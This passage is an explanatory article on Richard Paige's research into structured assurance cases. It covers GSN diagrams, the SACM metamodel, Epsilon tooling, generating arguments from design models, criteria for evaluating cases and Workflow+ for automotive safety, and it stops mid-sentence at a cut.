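# Richard Paige on structured assurance cases for autonomous and AI-enabled systems

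## Paige's career and the basics of assurance cases

Richard Paige is a professor of software engineering at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario. He works on model-driven engineering, in which developers work mainly with structured, machine-readable models that tools check and transform. Much of his work concerns safety-critical systems, such as those in cars and aircraft, where a software fault can kill. For such systems, engineers often prepare an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated environment. Nearly all of Paige's research is joint work. His dblp bibliography, *Richard F. Paige*, lists only two publications from 2016 to 2025 under his name alone, and neither is about assurance.

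Paige completed his doctorate in computer science at the University of Toronto in 1997 and then taught for four years at York University in Canada. In 2001 he moved to the University of York in England, where he worked full-time until 2018 and became Professor and Chair of Enterprise Systems in 2009. He joined McMaster University's Department of Computing and Software in January 2019. McMaster's page *Dr. Richard Paige* lists his current posts as professor, Joseph Ip Distinguished Engineering Professor and chair. In 2020 he also became director of the McMaster Centre for Software Certification (McSCert). Mark Lawford, a co-founder of the centre and a regular co-author of Paige's, appears to have since taken over as director. McMaster's page *Dr. Mark Lawford* gives him that title, and Paige's page no longer includes it among his titles, although its timeline still does.

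### Assurance cases and how GSN draws them

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) note in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* that nuclear, defence, aviation and railway regulators commonly build their approval processes around safety cases.

Suppose a manufacturer is preparing an assurance case for a car's electronic brakes, in which a sensor reads the pedal and a controller sends a command to each wheel. The main claim is that the braking function is acceptably safe on public roads. The evidence includes a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of component failures that could lead to a given hazard) and a report of tests on the controller. Engineers have identified two hazards: H1, in which the brakes ignore the pedal, and H2, in which they engage without a command. The argument connects the evidence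 to the claim by reasoning that the function is acceptably safe if the design controls both hazards, and that the fault tree is evidence about H1 and the test report about H2. Without this argument, a reviewer would have both documents but no explanation of why they support the claim.

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram notation for setting out this reasoning. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, under the influence of Stephen Toulmin's work on how arguments are built. Its current definition is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which practitioners and academics maintain through the Safety-Critical Systems Club. In GSN, the braking case would have these elements:

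| Element | Shape | Text | Attached to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Rectangle | The braking function is acceptably safe on public roads | Top of the diagram |
| Strategy S1 | Parallelogram | Argument over all identified hazards | G1 |
| Context C1 | Box with rounded ends | Hazard log for the braking function | S1 |
| Assumption A1 | Oval marked "A" | The hazard log is complete | S1 |
| Goal G2 | Rectangle | No single failure makes the brakes ignore the pedal | S1 |
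| Goal G3 | Rectangle | The brakes never engage without a command | S1 |
| Solution Sn1 | Circle | Fault tree for H1 | G2 |
| Solution Sn2 | Circle | Controller test report | G3 |

Two kinds of arrow join the shapes. Arrows with solid heads mean "supported by" and run downward from G1 through S1 to G2 and G3, and from each of those to its solution. Arrows with hollow heads mean "in context of" and link the strategy to C1 and A1. A goal must be a full statement that could be true or false, whereas a solution is a noun phrase because it only refers to evidence. The arrows must not form a loop, so no goal can support itself. A small hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning nobody has argued for it yet.

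Setting the argument out this way makes weak steps easier to see. G3 contains the word "never", but a test report covers only the situations tested, so a reviewer could fairly ask for more evidence than Sn2. Assumption A1 applies to everything below S1, so the whole branch needs to be reviewed again if a third hazard is found. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group cautions that a GSN diagram documents what its author asserts and does not establish that the argument is true.

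### Arguing for a product and following a process

The braking case is an argument about one product. An older and still common way to justify safety is to show that the developers followed a prescribed process. According to the McMaster Centre for Software Certification, certification of critical software typically rests on the rigour of its development process, but process alone cannot guarantee that the software is safe. Researchers at the centre study what kinds of evidence from the software itself would be enough, and how to combine them into an argument.

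In a process justification, the braking team would report that it analysed the hazards, reviewed each requirement and tested the code as thoroughly as a standard requires. The team could do all of this and still produce a controller that misreads the pedal in freezing weather. In a product argument, the team has to state what this controller does about H1 and H2, and in which conditions.

Process and product arguments are hard to separate in practice. A test report is only as good as the testing, so a product argument usually needs to include who ran the tests and how. Standards also require both kinds of argument. ISO 26262, the international functional safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, describes development activities at length and also mandates a safety case, as Matsuno and Yamamoto (2013) point out in *An implementation of GSN community standard*.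 A carmaker that has followed every prescribed step may therefore still need to show the reviewer that the car itself is safe. Partly for this reason, Workflow+, the McMaster framework that Paige later worked on, models the process and its outputs together.

### Models, metamodels and Epsilon

A GSN diagram in a drawing program is only a picture, so software cannot check whether its circles and rectangles are combined sensibly. Model-driven engineering replaces the picture with a model, a structured description that a program can read. A metamodel defines which elements and relations a model may contain, and a model that follows a metamodel is called an instance of it.

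For the car, a metamodel of hazard logs might define two types of element, Hazard and Safety Requirement, and a rule that each Hazard must link to at least one Safety Requirement. The log for the electronic brakes, with H1, H2 and their requirements, is an instance of this metamodel. If an engineer adds H3 and forgets to link it to a requirement, a tool can report the omission. Similarly, a GSN metamodel defines goals, strategies, solutions and the permitted links between them, and the argument from G1 down to Sn2 is an instance of it. Wei and colleagues mention the error of attaching a solution directly to a strategy, which GSN forbids. An automatic check will find this error in a model, but a person has to spot it in a drawing.

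Epsilon is a family of languages and tools for writing such checks and other operations on models. Paige was part of the team that developed it at York. University of York's *Eclipse Epsilon* dates the work from 2004 and names Rolls-Royce, NASA, Siemens and Thales among its industrial users. At its core is the Epsilon Object Language (EOL), a scripting language for querying and changing models. More specialised languages build on EOL, and Eclipse Epsilon's *Documentation* describes about ten. Three of them, together with EOL itself, cover most of what an assurance engineer would want to automate:

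- EOL queries a model. A short script could collect every hazard in the braking log that has no test result.
- The Epsilon Transformation Language (ETL) produces one model from another, for instance by creating a GSN goal for each hazard in the log.
- The Epsilon Validation Language (EVL) checks constraints, including constraints that span two models. It could confirm that each hazard in the log has a goal in the argument, and offer a repair where one is missing.
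- The Epsilon Generation Language (EGL) produces text from a model, such as the written report that goes to a regulator.

These scripts access models through a connectivity layer that hides differences between file formats. The hazard log may well be an Excel spreadsheet while the controller design is in Simulink, a common tool for modelling control systems. Epsilon can query both and check one against the other without engineers having to move everything into a single tool first. A validation script can confirm that a goal exists for H1, but, as with GSN, somebody still has to judge whether the goal is true.

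### The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel

If each toolmaker writes its own GSN metamodel, a case built in one tool may not open properly in another. Wei and colleagues found this to be a common problem. The Object Management Group, an industry consortium that publishes computing standards, addresses it with the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard metamodel for building and exchanging assurance cases. SACM began as two metamodels, one for arguments and one for evidence. Version 1.0 put them in a common container in 2013, and version 2.0, set out in *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2018), integrated them properly.

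An assurance case in SACM is a package that holds three kinds of smaller package. One kind, the argument package, contains claims and the relations between them. Each claim is labelled with its status. In the braking case, G1 would be "asserted", A1 "assumed", and G3 "needs support" until its evidence arrived. If a test car then braked by itself, the engineers could attach a counter-argument and mark G3 "defeated".

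Artifact packages hold the evidence and its history. The controller test report would appear there along with the test activity that produced it, the engineers who took part, the technique they used and the dates. An argument about a product therefore has a set place for facts about process.

Terminology packages define the vocabulary. Wei and colleagues give the example "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated." "Hazard" becomes a category, "sufficiently mitigated" becomes a stock expression, and "H1" becomes a term that points to the actual entry in the hazard log and can hold a query to retrieve it. SACM does not specify how such pointers to outside files should work. This is a gap in a standard meant for exchange, because two conforming tools could store the same link in incompatible ways.

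GSN is a notation that people draw and read, and SACM is a structure in which tools can store what they drew. Most elements translate directly. Goals, assumptions and justifications become SACM claims, and solutions become references to artifacts. Strategies are harder to translate because a GSN strategy is a box between one goal and the goals below it, while SACM treats reasoning as a note attached to a link. To translate S1, a program has to find the goal above it (G1) and the goals below it (G2 and G3), create a single inference from G2 and G3 to G1, and attach the text of S1 to that inference.

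This translation comes from the 2019 article already cited, the main paper on model-based assurance with SACM. Its authors are Ran Wei, Tim Kelly, Xiaotian Dai, Shuai Zhao and Richard Hawkins, all then at York. Paige was not an author, but Wei and colleagues wrote the translation in ETL, which he, Dimitrios Kolovos and Fiona Polack had presented in 2008. Paige also wrote a 2015 paper with Hawkins, Kelly and others on generating assurance cases from design models. That method needed an additional weaving model, which records the links between elements of other models. Wei and colleagues argue that SACM can hold the necessary rules without one.

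They also call SACM more powerful than GSN, a judgement to treat with some caution because they describe themselves as SACM's principal contributors (and as the originators of GSN). The judgement is also partly out of date, since the 2021 version of the GSN standard added a specific means of expressing a counter-argument, which GSN lacked in 2019.

Jose Luis de la Vara gave an early and less favourable outside view of SACM in *Current and Necessary Insights into SACM*, a 2014 position paper. He complained that version 1.0 contained little about how to use the standard, its benefits or its limits. He reviewed 28 publications that had analysed, implemented or discussed SACM and found that 15 of them only mentioned a possible relationship with it. The standard included two small examples, an industrial press and a Bluetooth security case, and he found only one realistic worked example elsewhere.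 Most of SACM's classes appeared in no example, so he saw no evidence that anyone needed them. He also questioned how widespread the interest was, because people connected with a single European research project, OPENCOSS, had contributed to 12 of the 22 publications on safety. De la Vara worked on that project himself. He carried out the review alone and concedes that he may have missed some publications as a result.

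Five years later, his complaint still applied to version 2.0. Wei and colleagues found limited information on intended use in its text, and wrote their article largely to supply it. They included a simplified worked example from European train control that shows only the top-level claims. According to *ACCESS* (2024), a paper on engineering safety-critical systems around their assurance cases, in March 2024 there were still no approaches or tools for building a complete model-based assurance case with SACM.

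The standard is still being revised. The Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the formal version that tools should follow, and a beta of version 2.4 appeared in September 2026. SACM now has its own graphical notation, which it lacked in 2019. Version 2.3 added a profile that lets tools for UML, the most widely used software modelling language, work with SACM concepts. Editors' notes in an Object Management Group working draft describe 2.4 as the version that "now supports all concepts from GSN", which implies that version 2.3 may lack exact counterparts for some GSN constructs.

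## Generating an assurance case from design models and judging its quality

SACM gives tools a common way to store an assurance case, but people still have to write the case and decide whether to believe it. Paige has worked on both problems. At York he helped develop a program that fills in much of an argument from a system's design models. Later, at McMaster, he co-wrote a set of criteria for judging finished cases.

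### Argument patterns and "cartoon arguments"

Engineers who have argued that one braking system is safe will probably argue for the next one in much the same way. An argument pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of each system. A goal in the pattern might be "{Function} is acceptably safe", where the team replaces {Function} with "Electronic braking". Some parts of a pattern repeat, such as a goal that appears once for each function in the design, and others let the team choose between lines of argument. Teams normally fill in patterns by hand, with details from design documents or the engineers.

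*Weaving an Assurance Case from Design* (2015), which Paige wrote with Richard Hawkins, Ibrahim Habli, Kolovos and Kelly, criticises many real assurance arguments as "cartoon arguments", which follow a common high-level pattern but contain too little detail about the actual system. A cartoon argument for a car's brakes might claim that the team has controlled all hazards and cite "hazard analysis" and "test results", without identifying the hazards, the tests or the version of the controller, so it would fit almost any car.

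The underlying difficulty is checking an argument against the real design and analyses. Hawkins and colleagues call this a big challenge for safety cases. They say Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan highlighted the problem.

### How the weaving method works

Their remedy is a program that fills in the pattern directly from the models engineers used to design and analyse the system. The program needs three inputs.

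One is the argument pattern, as a machine-readable GSN model. The GSN standard had no metamodel at the time, so the team extended SACM's. They divided SACM's general Claim into GSN goals, assumptions, justifications and those context elements that assert something. They also added a way to mark choices and repetition, because GSN's pattern notation was richer than anything in SACM's core.

The program also needs the models that contain the facts. A pattern about how a component behaves when it fails might draw on four of them:

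| Blank in the pattern | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| Component | Architecture model in AADL, a language for describing a system's hardware and software |
| Component error model | AADL error model, which lists the ways the component can go wrong |
| Error effect | Results of a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works out the consequences of each failure |
| Stage | Model of the FMEA process |

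The remaining input, the weaving model, links each blank to the type of design element that can fill it and records how the other models relate to each other. For example, a failure in the FMEA results should correspond to an error type in the AADL error model. Engineers who fill in patterns by hand rely on the same links but often leave them undocumented. Because the weaving model refers to element types rather than particular components, the program can apply it to any system whose models follow the same metamodels.

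The program, written in EOL, then works in four steps:

1. It finds the elements of the pattern that contain blanks.
2. It queries the weaving model to find out what information each blank needs.
3. It retrieves that information from the design and analysis models.
4. It outputs the completed argument, which engineers can view and edit in a GSN tool.

Where the pattern calls for repetition, the program creates a copy of the goal and everything below it for each matching element in the design model. If a blank has no machine-readable source, the program leaves it for a person to fill. Such a blank may mean that something is missing from the design or the analysis.

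Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai's AdvoCATE tool could already fill in patterns automatically from a table of entries. Hawkins and colleagues object that someone first has to extract those entries from the models by hand, and may misread or miscopy them.

### The encryption controller

The paper's worked example, from the computer scientist John Rushby, is a controller that encrypts messages. Messages arrive in clear text from a "red" network and leave on a "black" one. Each message consists of content and a header with routing information. The black network has to read the header to deliver the message, so the controller encrypts only the content.

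The controller has four software components, called red, black, crypto and bypass. Its overall security policy is that no unencrypted message content may reach the black network. Crypto's local policy is to encrypt everything that leaves on its outgoing channel. Bypass carries the headers around the encryption, and its local policy is to let through only valid protocol headers.

The pattern argues that a system enforces its policy because each trusted component enforces a local policy and because the components fit together properly. A "trusted" component here is one whose correct behaviour the overall policy depends on. Hawkins and colleagues do not print the finished argument, but the pattern and the policies imply goals like these:

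| Goal in the pattern | Goal for the controller |
|---|---|
| The system enforces its security policy | The encryption controller enforces its security policy |
| Trusted component X enforces its local policy | Crypto enforces its local policy |
| (the same goal, repeated) | Bypass enforces its local policy |
| The composition of the system guarantees the policy | The composition of the controller guarantees the policy |

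The program finds two trusted components in the AADL model, crypto and bypass, and creates a goal for each. The red and black components don't need goals. Even if an attacker had rewritten red, anything it sent would have to pass through crypto, which would encrypt it, or through bypass, which would reject it unless it was a valid header. Black receives only what those two let through. This reasoning holds only if no other route connects red to black, so the pattern also has a goal about composition.

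### Correct links and sound reasoning

The program can fill in every blank correctly and still produce a bad argument. Suppose an attacker altered the red component so that it hid pieces of each message inside valid headers, perhaps by varying an optional field. Bypass would let the headers through, as its local policy allows, and message content would reach the black network unencrypted. The controller would then violate its security policy even though the goals for crypto and bypass were both true.

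The composition goal should rule out this leak, but Hawkins and colleagues describe that part of the argument as ensuring that components affect each other only over defined paths, and the leak uses one. They mention more detailed patterns for composition, which may deal with the problem. Either way, a person has to notice the problem, because the program only copies names and facts into reasoning that someone else has written.

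Errors in the design model also carry over into the assurance case. If the architect forgot to mark bypass as trusted, the program would count one trusted component and create one goal. The resulting argument would have no blanks left and look complete.

The authors do not claim that their method checks the reasoning. They describe writing a pattern as creative engineering that will remain largely manual, and they propose automation only after people have reviewed and accepted the pattern. They also cite Rushby's distinction between doubt about an argument's logic and doubt about whether its writers understand the system and its surroundings. Rushby thinks formal methods could eliminate doubt about the logic, but that the rest will always need expert judgement.

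Hawkins and colleagues are also modest about their results, which show only that the method is feasible. The controller is a small system with two trusted components. They left testing the method on larger systems and on patterns from industry to later research, and planned to try it on patterns that a car-industry working group was then developing for ISO 26262.

### Twelve criteria for judging a case

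If a program cannot tell whether an argument is sound, a reviewer has to, and reviewers need criteria. Thomas Chowdhury, Alan Wassyng, Paige and Lawford proposed a list in *Criteria to Systematically Evaluate (Safety) Assurance Cases* (2019). Their *Systematic Evaluation of (Safety) Assurance Cases* (2020) added a step-by-step procedure. *Assurance Case Templates* (2021), Chowdhury's McMaster doctoral thesis, supervised by Wassyng, gives the fullest account. It extends both papers, so some of the detail may be Chowdhury's alone.

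Five of the criteria concern the structure of a case and seven concern its content:

| Criterion | Group | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Structure | The case follows the rules of its notation |
| Traceability | Structure | Evidence links to specific development documents, and the case links to its earlier versions |
| Robustness | Structure | A likely change affects only a small part of the case |
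| Understandability | Structure | The layout makes the case easy to read and navigate |
| Efficiency | Structure | The structure saves work for developers and reviewers |
| Convincing basis | Content | The main claim is clear and achievable, the reasoning is explicit, and the authors have guarded against confirmation bias |
| Rigour of the argument | Content | Each step explains why the lower claims make the higher one true |
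| Quality of the hazard analysis | Content | Competent people used a suitable method, and every hazard has a mitigation |
| Arguing completeness | Content | An argument supports words such as "all" |
| Repeated arguments | Content | A reused argument suits its new place |
| ALARP | Content | Remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", so reducing it further would cost disproportionately more |
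| Confidence | Content | Any estimate of trust in the case comes from a recognised method |

For each criterion, Chowdhury gives separate advice to the developers of a case and to external reviewers such as regulators. Developers know the system better, but reviewers are less likely to share the project team's assumptions.

The content criteria are more demanding, and the braking case from the previous section illustrates them. Chowdhury gives "System X is safe" as an example of a main claim that no team could achieve. "The brakes are safe" fails for the same reason, because it sets no limits on the conditions. The claim that the braking function is acceptably safe on public roads is better, provided the case also defines "acceptably safe" and identifies the version of the controller.

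Rigour is harder to achieve. In the braking case, strategy S1 reads "Argument over all identified hazards". This explains how the team divided the main goal, but not why controlling H1 and H2 would make the braking function acceptably safe, so the step fails Chowdhury's criterion. It could pass if the team added that H1 and H2 are the only ways the function can cause serious harm, and that the remaining risk from each is below a stated limit. A reviewer could then dispute those specific claims. Chowdhury does not require formal logic, partly because a completely formal argument may need unrealistic assumptions.

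To guard against confirmation bias, the team should decide what would count as good evidence before collecting it. Suppose the engineers test the brakes in many conditions and then cite only the favourable reports. Their evidence fails this criterion, even if every cited report is accurate. It would pass if they had specified the temperatures and road surfaces in advance and reported all the results. Chowdhury also wants developers to write down possible objections to their claims and explain how they answered them.

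The completeness criterion applies to assumption A1, that the hazard log is complete. Assuming this without an argument does not meet the criterion, because nobody can list every hazard to check the log against. Chowdhury would expect an argument that the team made a serious attempt to find more hazards, for example by having qualified people repeat the analysis with a different method. Other completeness claims are easier to support. Testers cannot try every combination of inputs to a large program, but they can use established measures of test coverage. For a small mathematical function, engineers can sometimes prove that they have specified an output for every input.

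The rationale for each criterion rests on engineering practice and earlier literature. The definition of robustness is from Kelly, the warning about confirmation bias comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, and the discussion of rigour draws on Rushby. None of the rationales uses data on which flaws in assurance cases have led to unsafe products.

### The coffee-cup trial

The evaluation procedure turns each criterion into a set of rules. A reviewer applies the rules, notes any errors and makes recommendations of varying urgency. Chowdhury tried all twelve criteria on an assurance case for a disposable coffee cup, first as its developer and then as an external reviewer. The thesis also evaluates two air-traffic cases, one of them only for syntax and traceability.

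The coffee-cup case is an argument that the cup is safe in its intended environment and uses. It relies on two hazard analyses that used different methods and found the same 50 hazards. The evaluation exposed weaknesses, all of which a developer could act on: eight claims had no supporting argument, many arguments lacked context or justification, and the case included objections to itself with no accompanying evidence.

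Other parts of the trial suggest that the rules mainly measure the quality of the document. The traceability rules require each piece of evidence to refer to a specific section of a document. The coffee-cup case uses references such as "x.y.15", where x stands for a chapter and y for a section. Chowdhury accepts these references and recommends no action, although a reviewer could not use them to find the fault tree. Chowdhury also rates every subclaim as clear, but describes one of them first as a claim about the analysts' competence and elsewhere as a claim that the analysis method is best practice. This inconsistency may be a slip in the write-up, but applying the rules did not reveal it.

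The confidence criterion has a similar weakness. To test it, Chowdhury borrowed a method from Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues, in which experts estimate how far each piece of evidence is sufficient. For claims that contribute independently to a higher claim, the method takes a weighted average:

sufficiency of the higher claim = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is the sufficiency of each lower claim and w is its weight. Suppose four claims have equal weights, and the experts rate three of them at 0.9 and the fourth at 0.1. The higher claim then scores 0.7. If it is true only when all four lower claims are true, 0.7 is far too high. Chowdhury's rules require that experts approve the inputs and that the calculation follow a recommended approach. A reviewer could confirm that both requirements are met and still accept a misleading score.

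Some of the criteria do help a reviewer judge whether the safety claim is true. An experienced reviewer who applies the hazard-analysis criterion may know of a hazard that the case omits, and an objection that nobody can answer may reveal a real fault in the product. In both situations, the reviewer relies mostly on their own knowledge and uses the criterion to decide where to apply it. Chowdhury accepts that evaluation cannot be fully objective and aims only to make it less subjective. Chowdhury also acknowledges that a poor case may describe a safe product and that a compelling case may contain a fatal flaw.

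### Do assurance cases work?

Two of Paige's co-authors on the criteria, Wassyng and Lawford, had earlier been sceptical of safety cases. *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases*, a conference talk by Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues (2010), compared safety cases unfavourably with the codes that civil engineers follow. A Canadian standard for concrete buildings, for example, requires the concrete in thin shells to reach a strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days, which an inspector can measure. A safety case lets each manufacturer choose its own argument and evidence, so a regulator may face hundreds of one-off cases and have little chance to build expertise.

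Maibaum and colleagues liked safety cases as a way of organising an argument, but found that research on them had produced very few tools to help a regulator decide whether to accept one. They also thought safety cases encouraged the software industry to keep avoiding standard, well-tested designs.

A year later, Mats Heimdahl, a software engineering researcher at the University of Minnesota, asked in *Assurance Cases and Software* (2011) whether there was "any evidence". He was critical of the existing process standards, which he summed up as following steps, producing documents and hoping for the best, but his talk was mostly about the evidence used in assurance cases. He argued that statistical testing cannot establish the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. He also argued that the usual measures of test coverage are poor guides to how many faults the tests will find,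 and that their usefulness depends on how the program is written. A mathematical proof, in his account, applies to a model of the software in a model of its environment, and either model may be wrong. If Heimdahl is right, even a well-built argument may rest on weak evidence.

The 2019 and 2020 papers address part of this criticism. They give regulators a common list of questions and a fixed way of working through them, which should make reviews more consistent. Chowdhury concludes from the coffee-cup trial that systematic and comprehensive evaluation is feasible. However, the procedure ends in recommendations, and the regulator still has to decide whether the case is good enough. It also does not supply the stronger kinds of evidence about software that Heimdahl found lacking.

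Chowdhury's thesis contains one example of an assurance argument helping to find a real flaw, from a 2018 paper that Paige did not co-write. Chowdhury and colleagues built an assurance case template, which is a complete case for a family of products, for wireless software updates to cars. They compared it with sample code for Uptane, a framework for securing such updates. The template required secure communication, but the sample code sent requests to a time server as unsigned plain text, which an attacker could alter. The requirement came from a standard threat analysis, so engineers might have found the flaw from that analysis alone.

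The criteria would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could plant known errors in several assurance cases and have independent reviewers assess them, with only half using the criteria. This would show whether the criteria help people find more errors and agree more often. The coffee-cup trial had no such comparison. Showing that assurance cases make products safer would be much harder, because serious accidents are rare and companies that write careful cases may also engineer more carefully.

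## Workflow+ and the safety of automated vehicles

Chowdhury's criteria apply to an existing assurance case. Workflow+ starts earlier, with the plan for the safety work. It models processes, their outputs and the constraints on both, and engineers build assurance arguments from those constraints. The McMaster Centre for Software Certification has been developing it with General Motors, as Annable, Lawford and colleagues explain in *Using Workflow+ to Assure Safety of Automotive Over-the-Air Software Updates* (2024), a set of slides that Paige co-wrote. In *Lessons Learned Building a Tool for Workflow+*, Annable, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe it as a response to pressure on carmakers from the growing complexity of vehicles and the higher level of safety assurance that higher levels of autonomy need.

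Zinovy Diskin, Nicholas Annable, Wassyng and Lawford wrote the foundation paper, which appeared in 2019, before anyone had begun building a tool. Paige was not a co-author of that paper, but he co-wrote *Model-driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) and most of the later papers.

### A plan and a record of its execution

Diskin, Annable and colleagues (2019), in *Assurance via Workflow+ Modelling and Conformance*, call a system acceptably safe for a given use and environment if the manufacturer's safety process is well defined for systems of that kind and the team has carried it out well for this particular system.

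Workflow+ expresses both conditions as comparisons between models. Before development starts, experts write a metamodel that serves as the plan. It sets out the processes to perform, the data each one uses and produces, and the constraints on that data. As the team works, it fills in an instance of the metamodel, which records what the team did and found. The first comparison checks this record against the plan. The second checks the plan against a further model of the relevant standards, company rules and expert knowledge, although Diskin and colleagues left the exact definition of that check to future work.

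The constraints are either syntactic or semantic. A syntactic constraint concerns structure, such as a rule that every hazard must have exactly one risk rating, and a program can check it. A semantic constraint concerns whether the content is right. A person reviews the work and records the answer as true or false, and the constraint is met only if the answer is true. For example, a hazard rated 2 on a four-point scale when it deserves a 4 passes the syntactic check, and only a reviewer can catch the mistake.

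Each constraint supports a terminal claim, a plain-language statement of what the constraint guarantees. Derived claims follow from combinations of other claims, up to a top claim about the system. If the record satisfies all the original constraints, and every step from lower claims to higher ones is sound, then the top claim is true of the system.

### Hazard identification for the electronic brakes

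ISO 26262 requires a hazard analysis early in development. *Generating Assurance Cases Using Workflow+ Models* (Annable, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) models the first step of this analysis, hazard identification. *Interface Contracts for Workflow+ Models* (Paige, Polack and colleagues, 2022) gives a simplified version.

The process starts from an item definition, which describes what the function should do and where it will operate. Engineers use it to produce a set of hazards. One review checks whether each hazard is stated at the level of the whole vehicle, and another checks whether any hazard is missing. For the electronic brakes from the earlier sections, the plan and record might look like this:

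| Constraint in the plan | Type | Record for the brakes | Terminal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item definition contains at least one behaviour | Syntactic | "Pressing the pedal slows the car" | The item definition describes the braking function |
| Every hazard has one review result | Syntactic | Results present for H1 and H2 | Someone has reviewed every hazard |
| Every hazard is at vehicle level | Semantic | True for H1 and H2 | Every hazard describes what the car does |
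| No hazard is missing | Semantic | True | The hazard set is complete |

Suppose the engineers first wrote H1 as "the brakes ignore the pedal". A reviewer could reject this because it describes a component, so the third constraint would fail. The engineers might rewrite H1 as "the car does not slow when the driver presses the pedal" and submit it again. Once all four constraints hold, the terminal claims together support the derived claim that the hazard set for the braking function is correct and complete.

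Generating the argument for a particular car adds little new text. The experts planned the claims along with the metamodel, so the remaining task is to check whether the constraints hold in the record. If an engineer later adds H3 and nobody reviews it, its result is missing, the second constraint fails, and the derived claim is no longer supported.

The next step in the standard combines hazards with driving situations, since a hazard may matter when the car is moving but not when it is parked. Later, the team looks up a risk rating in a table. A program can do this, so people need only verify the look-up once rather than review every rating.

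Paige and colleagues point out that the constraints in this scheme apply to a finished record and do not control when a process may begin or end. A team could start combining hazards with driving situations before anyone had reviewed either list. To close this gap, they propose adding contracts to each process, with a precondition for starting and a postcondition for finishing. In their example, the completeness review cannot begin until every hazard has passed its own review. The postcondition of a review requires only that the reviewer reach an answer, so a negative answer completes the review. Hazard identification, however, stays open until the hazard set passes.

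### What a satisfied constraint is worth

The entry "no hazard is missing: true" records a reviewer's opinion rather than a fact about the brakes. Paige and colleagues say that checklists and brainstorming make a missing hazard less likely but cannot rule one out. The reviews are partly subjective, though detailed guidance and several reviewers can help. Paige and colleagues recommend documenting each such uncertainty in the safety case, along with what the team did about it.

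In the GSN braking case, assumption A1 is that the hazard log is complete. Workflow+ replaces this assumption with a review that has an author, a date and a result. This is an improvement because a regulator can ask the reviewer how they reached the result. However, if the reviewer never thought of ice on the pedal sensor, the constraint is satisfied even though that hazard is missing from the log.

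Diskin and colleagues make a similar point about the many arguments that infer a system is safe because the team has identified all hazards and protected the system against each one. If a hazard is anything that can make the system unsafe, this inference holds by definition and gives a regulator no information. The regulator needs to know whether the planned process reliably finds hazards and leads to adequate protection. Diskin and colleagues say that the Workflow+ formalism does not settle this by itself, so they rely on experience with similar systems and on expert analysis of whatever is new. Much of a self-driving car is new and there is less experience to draw on, so the plan is hardest to justify for these cars, even though carmakers need it most for them.

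### The dispute with GSN

The 2019 paper also criticizes GSN. Diskin and colleagues took an example from the GSN standard, a control system with three hazards, and rebuilt it in Workflow+. They found that the assumption that all hazards had been identified was in the wrong place. It supported a goal that covers only "identified" hazards and so does not need it. It should have supported the step from that goal to overall safety. They also objected that the branches on controlling hazards and developing the protection systems appear independent, although the first depends on the second. A single piece of evidence also covered the fault tree analyses of two hazards, although a team could do one analysis well and the other badly.

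Diskin and colleagues conclude that GSN "does not fulfil its promises". One example is weak support for such a broad conclusion, particularly since they acknowledge that the example's main purpose was to show how GSN's symbols fit together. Deleting the word "identified" would also have fixed the first error. Still, the example had been in the standard for eight years, which shows that many expert readers can miss a logical error in a GSN diagram. Diskin and colleagues argue that such errors come from leaving the flow of data implicit. They describe Workflow+ as GSN with the data flow, the constraints and the check of record against plan made explicit.

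### Keeping system detail out of the argument

A complete record of a car's development would be enormous, and an argument that repeated it would be unreadable. In their 2024 slides, Annable and colleagues say that including system details cluttered their arguments even in a toy example. The details also made the arguments hard to reuse, because changing any detail changed the argument.

They illustrate the problem with one kind of required evidence that occurs three times in a record. If each occurrence has its own claim, the argument grows with the system. They propose a single claim that covers every occurrence. Suppose the braking log contains hazards H1, H2 and H3. The claim "every hazard is at vehicle level" replaces three separate claims that each say this of one hazard. If the team adds H4, the wording stays the same and only the check has to run again.

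The hazard names, the design's mitigation of each hazard, and the individual review results move from the argument into the evidence. Test plans and results stay in the test documentation, and the argument's only claims about testing are that every test was adequately planned and passed. Context, assumptions and possible objections move into small local arguments between a piece of evidence and its terminal claim. Annable and colleagues say that nothing is lost, because links connect each claim to the data beneath it. A reviewer who doubts the claim about hazards, for example, can follow the links to the entry for H2.

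The 2015 weaving program does the opposite when a pattern calls for repetition, creating a separate goal for each matching element. The argument also comes close to the "cartoon arguments" that Paige and his York colleagues criticised, because "every test passed" would fit almost any car. Its links to the models distinguish it from those arguments, but someone who receives it as a printed report, without the models, would have little way of seeing the difference.

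In *Principled Safety Assurance Arguments*, Annable, Lawford and colleagues (2026) develop these ideas into principles for structuring the information that an argument uses. They identify two major obstacles to arguments that are sound, understandable and able to withstand change: unnecessary system detail and the lack of a workable, systematic way to generate such arguments. They present the principles in terms of Workflow+ but consider them relevant to assurance cases in general.

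### Tracing the effects of a software update

Carmakers usually develop new vehicles by modifying existing ones. In *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems* (2024), Annable, Askarpour and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell how a change affects the safety of a vehicle that engineers have already assured. Change impact analysis identifies the data, processes and claims that a change may affect. Annable and colleagues use the links in Workflow+ models to do this, so that a team can update its safety case without starting again.

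Over-the-air updates, which a carmaker sends directly to vehicles, make the problem more urgent. In a workshop, a technician can inspect the car, check that an update succeeded and undo it if it failed. When a car updates itself in a driveway, software has to do all of this. It must determine the car's condition, components and maintenance history, and be able to restore the old version if the update fails, or the driver may be stranded. Even after a successful update, the driver may not know how the car should now behave. Each update also creates a new variant of the car, and some of the code may come from suppliers who do not reveal how it works.

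Suppose an update allows the braking controller to stop the car automatically when a camera detects an obstacle. With a Workflow+ model, the analysis could go like this:

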